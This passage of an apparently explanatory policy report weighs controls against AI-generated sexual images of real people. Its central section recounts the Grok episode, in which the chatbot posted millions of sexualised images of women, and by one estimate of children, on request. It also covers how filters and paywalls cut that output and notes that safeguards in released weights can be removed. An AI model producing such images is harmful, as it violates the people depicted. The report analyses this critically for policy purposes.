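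The study therefore gives good evidence that the two events didn't reduce activity on these forums, and weaker evidence that they increased it. It provides little evidence about enforcement of the Act, because the 48-hour removal duty only began in May 2026. The people it covers also already used specialist forums, and are much more committed than a schoolboy who follows an advertisement to a nudify app.

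Evidence from other fields is similarly mixed. Two large sites for sex advertisements closed after the United States passed two laws against online sex trafficking in 2018. Research cited by Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found that advertisements and visits to offshore sites had risen significantly within months, but found no apparent effect on violence against women. Studies of extremist forums, dark-web markets and cybercrime services also found that users moved or rebuilt. Some bans by social media platforms reduced activity and abusive language on those platforms, but other studies found that users carried on elsewhere.

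Sellers of sex advertisements or illegal drugs have a strong reason to rebuild because their living depends on it. Many people who make fake nudes don't earn a living from it, which suggests that more of them would give up. However, someone who has an image model can keep using it without a supplier, unlike a drug buyer. The piracy research that Kamachee and colleagues cite is more encouraging, but film viewers had a legal alternative. These comparisons suggest that friction works best on casual users and that closing one site rarely disperses a committed community.

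### The Grok episode

The largest known burst of AI-generated sexual images of real people came from a closed model. xAI keeps the weights of the image generator in its chatbot, Grok, private. In late 2025, users of X, the social network xAI owns, could reply to someone's photograph and ask Grok to alter it, and Grok would post the result publicly. Many users asked it to undress women.

Requests surged on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days to 8 January, about 14 times as many as in the nine days before. The New York Times, which published the article, used AI models to classify 525,000 of the images and checked a selection by hand. It estimated that at least 1.8 million of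 all the images posted in those nine days were sexualised images of women.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that studies online abuse, used a broader definition that included men and children. It judged about 65% of a random sample of 20,000 images to be sexualised. Grok made 4.6 million images over 11 days, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, which suggests that about 3 million were sexualised.

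The Center's estimate of 23,000 sexualised images of children comes from 101 images in that sample. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and even the low end is appalling for 11 days on a mainstream social network. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes all 23,000 as CSAM, but the Center also counted people in underwear or swimwear, so some images may not meet the legal definition.

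By comparison, Conger and colleagues note that one of the largest specialist deepfake sites held 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. Those videos were generally more explicit than Grok's public pictures, so comparing the counts shows how far Grok spread the practice but not how severe each case was.

### How quickly did controls change Grok's output?

X acted within about two weeks of the surge. Around 9 January, it limited image generation by Grok's X account to paying users. On 14 January, it announced wider restrictions to stop Grok undressing real people, as Kapoor (2026) reported in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*.

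AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that 53% of a sample of 20,000 images from between 25 December and 1 January showed people in minimal clothing. By 13 and 14 January, the share had fallen below 10%. Most of this fall came before or on the day of X's announcement, so X had probably begun to tighten its filters earlier.

The total number of images fell too. Paying users had made only 22% of the images before the restriction, so the payment rule alone would have cut the total by 78% if they had kept making the same number. But as AI Forensics pointed out, the rule also meant that X was selling access to the feature.

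The fix didn't cover Grok's separate app and website, which still let people make images. Bloomberg Government's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported that the app didn't require a subscription. Pictures made there could be far more explicit than those on X. Desmarais (2026) reported for Euronews on 21 January that people were still making sexually explicit images with Grok. Apple later threatened to remove Grok from the App Store, according to a letter that Ding and colleagues cite through NBC News.

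Closed weights didn't make Grok safe, because xAI had every control a hosted service can have but chose not to use them well. Users asked for abusive pictures in plain language, so xAI could have refused the requests from the start. xAI had also built the generator into a social network, so each picture already had an audience, often including the woman it showed.

Closed weights made the repair possible, because X could change one service for everyone who used it. If xAI had published the generator's weights in December, the same change in January would have affected only its own servers.

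A single company's decision can also cause harm faster than a scattered community can. In November 2025, Kamachee and colleagues found that Grok's video generator was less associated with sexual content on Reddit than the leading open models. By January 2026, Grok had produced millions of sexualised images.

Governments acted at very different speeds. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok on 12 January, the day Ofcom opened an investigation into X. Ofcom (2026) was still publishing updates on that investigation in October, and in December Vergnolle still treated the European Commission's investigation as a test of EU enforcement. Early public pressure probably did more to change Grok's output than any formal decision.

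Nobody appears to have measured where people went after Grok refused their requests. Some may have stopped, and others may have used Grok's website, a nudify service or an open model.

### Which controls affect which users?

The table below combines this evidence with the results for each layer. "Measured" means someone observed the effect directly, and "inferred" means the effect follows from how the control works.

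| Layer | Uses a ready-made service | Downloads software and a derivative | Belongs to a group that makes and trades its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards in the weights | Some effect if the operator keeps them (inferred) | Little effect if an unprotected derivative is easy to find (inferred) | Short delay for people who can retrain a model (measured in laboratory tests) |
| Removal by model-hosting platforms | Unknown, because services may keep their own copies | Harder to find, but many deleted files survive (survival measured, effect on use unknown) | Little effect on people who already have copies (inferred) |
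| Checks at hosted services | Large effect on X (measured), but unknown how many people moved elsewhere | None at home (inferred) | None at home (inferred) |
| Closing a major site | Unknown | No fall in activity on other forums (measured) | No fall on public forums (measured), unknown in private groups |
| Marks of origin | Help to identify a picture but don't prevent it (inferred) | Little effect, because users can leave them out (inferred) | Little effect (inferred) |
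| Hash-matching | Blocks known copies on participating sites (inferred) | Same effect (inferred) | Little effect in encrypted groups (inferred) |
| Criminal law | Deterrence unknown | Deterrence unknown | Arrests (measured), but deterrence unknown |

The strongest measured effect is on people who rely on services, and it comes from one company. The most important gap in the evidence is the effect of deleting models, since Civitai's ban is the largest action any platform has taken. Ding and colleagues suggest studying whether the ban changed the number of sexual models elsewhere or the number of apps built on them. They also found no research on which models nudify apps use, so it is unknown whether deleting a derivative affects any app.

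### Is the cat already out of the bag?

Kamachee and colleagues reject what they call the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument against new controls. According to this common objection, one careful company's safeguards achieve little because capable models are already in circulation.

They mainly reply with the harm-reduction argument that a measure can be worthwhile without preventing every case. Even if a suitable model exists somewhere, a teenager with little technical skill may not find it or learn to run it. Safeguards also reduce accidental exposure and keep abusive uses from becoming normal. They can help with legal enforcement too, because someone who deliberately removed a protection can hardly claim to have made the picture by mistake.

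Kamachee and colleagues also argue that early decisions shape what later developers and users expect. They give the example of the LAION image collection, where people still use models trained on the version that contained abuse images. This is a good reason to take care before the first release, but it also supports the objection because it shows how long an early mistake can last.

The evidence is mixed on whether old models lose their appeal as better ones appear. In Cui and colleagues' collection from early 2026, software attributed 42.4% of the fully generated images to Stable Diffusion and SDXL, which date from 2022 and 2023, and 15.3% to the newer Flux. SDXL's share was twice as high for pictures of celebrities (36.4%) as for pictures of private individuals (18.2%), probably because the many celebrity adapters people have already made for it keep it useful.

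Among the videos, by contrast, 66.5% came from Wan, a model released in 2025, because the image models of 2022 can't do the same job. Developers therefore have much more influence over how easily people can abuse a new ability when they release the first models that have it than they do over still images when they release another image generator.

The objection is strongest for organised groups and for still pictures of celebrities, and weakest for people who have never installed a model and for abilities that no open model has yet.

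### What do lawful users pay?

Mistakes add up across layers, as benefits do. Suppose five controls each wrongly block 2% of lawful users. If the errors are independent, nearly 10% of lawful users are wrongly blocked at least once (1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 9.6%). If all five controls wrongly block the same people, only 2% are affected, but they may lose their models, payments and audience at the same time. Artists who make adult content and sex workers are the most likely to be affected this way, because their lawful work looks most like the material the controls target.

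Nobody appears to have measured how much lawful adult work platforms remove by mistake. Broader rules block more lawful work. After the scandal, X said it would no longer let anyone use Grok's X account to make images of real people in revealing clothing. As written, that rule also stops a swimwear designer from editing a photograph of herself. A rule against nudity alone would allow her edit but miss many of the pictures that women complained about. AI Forensics similarly notes that removing a Muslim woman's hijab in a picture can violate her without showing anything sexually explicit.

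Monitoring reduces privacy even when it makes no mistakes. To detect abuse, an operator has to examine everyone's prompts and photographs, including those of people editing family pictures or lawful intimate images of themselves. AI Forensics wants monitoring and reporting to be mandatory for all providers of general-purpose AI models. That would help catch abuse on services like Grok, but it would also create records of very personal requests that a company could leak or misuse. Running an open model at home avoids this, which is one of the lawful reasons for wanting one.

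Small organisations pay more per user for the same control because much of the cost is fixed. A €300,000-a-year review team costs 3 cents per user for a platform with 10 million users and €30 per user for one with 10,000. Kamachee and colleagues give the example of staged release, in which a developer first offers a model through its own servers, monitors misuse and publishes the weights later. A company that already runs a hosted service can do this fairly easily, but a university group may have no servers for the public to use.

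Filtering training data takes relatively little computing but has side effects. Casper and colleagues describe a filter for a language model that used less than 1% of the computing needed for training but threw out many harmless documents. A similar filter for an image model might discard medical pictures, classical paintings or photographs of breastfeeding, making the model worse at those subjects for everyone.

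The largest potential drawback is that developers stop publishing capable models. Casper and colleagues point out that the release of the language model DeepSeek R1 let independent researchers study the safety of a system close to the most advanced of its time. Open weights also let people who investigate abuse, such as Bouchaud and Semenzin, analyse sensitive material without sending it to another company. If only closed models remained, the public would depend more on the judgement of companies such as xAI.
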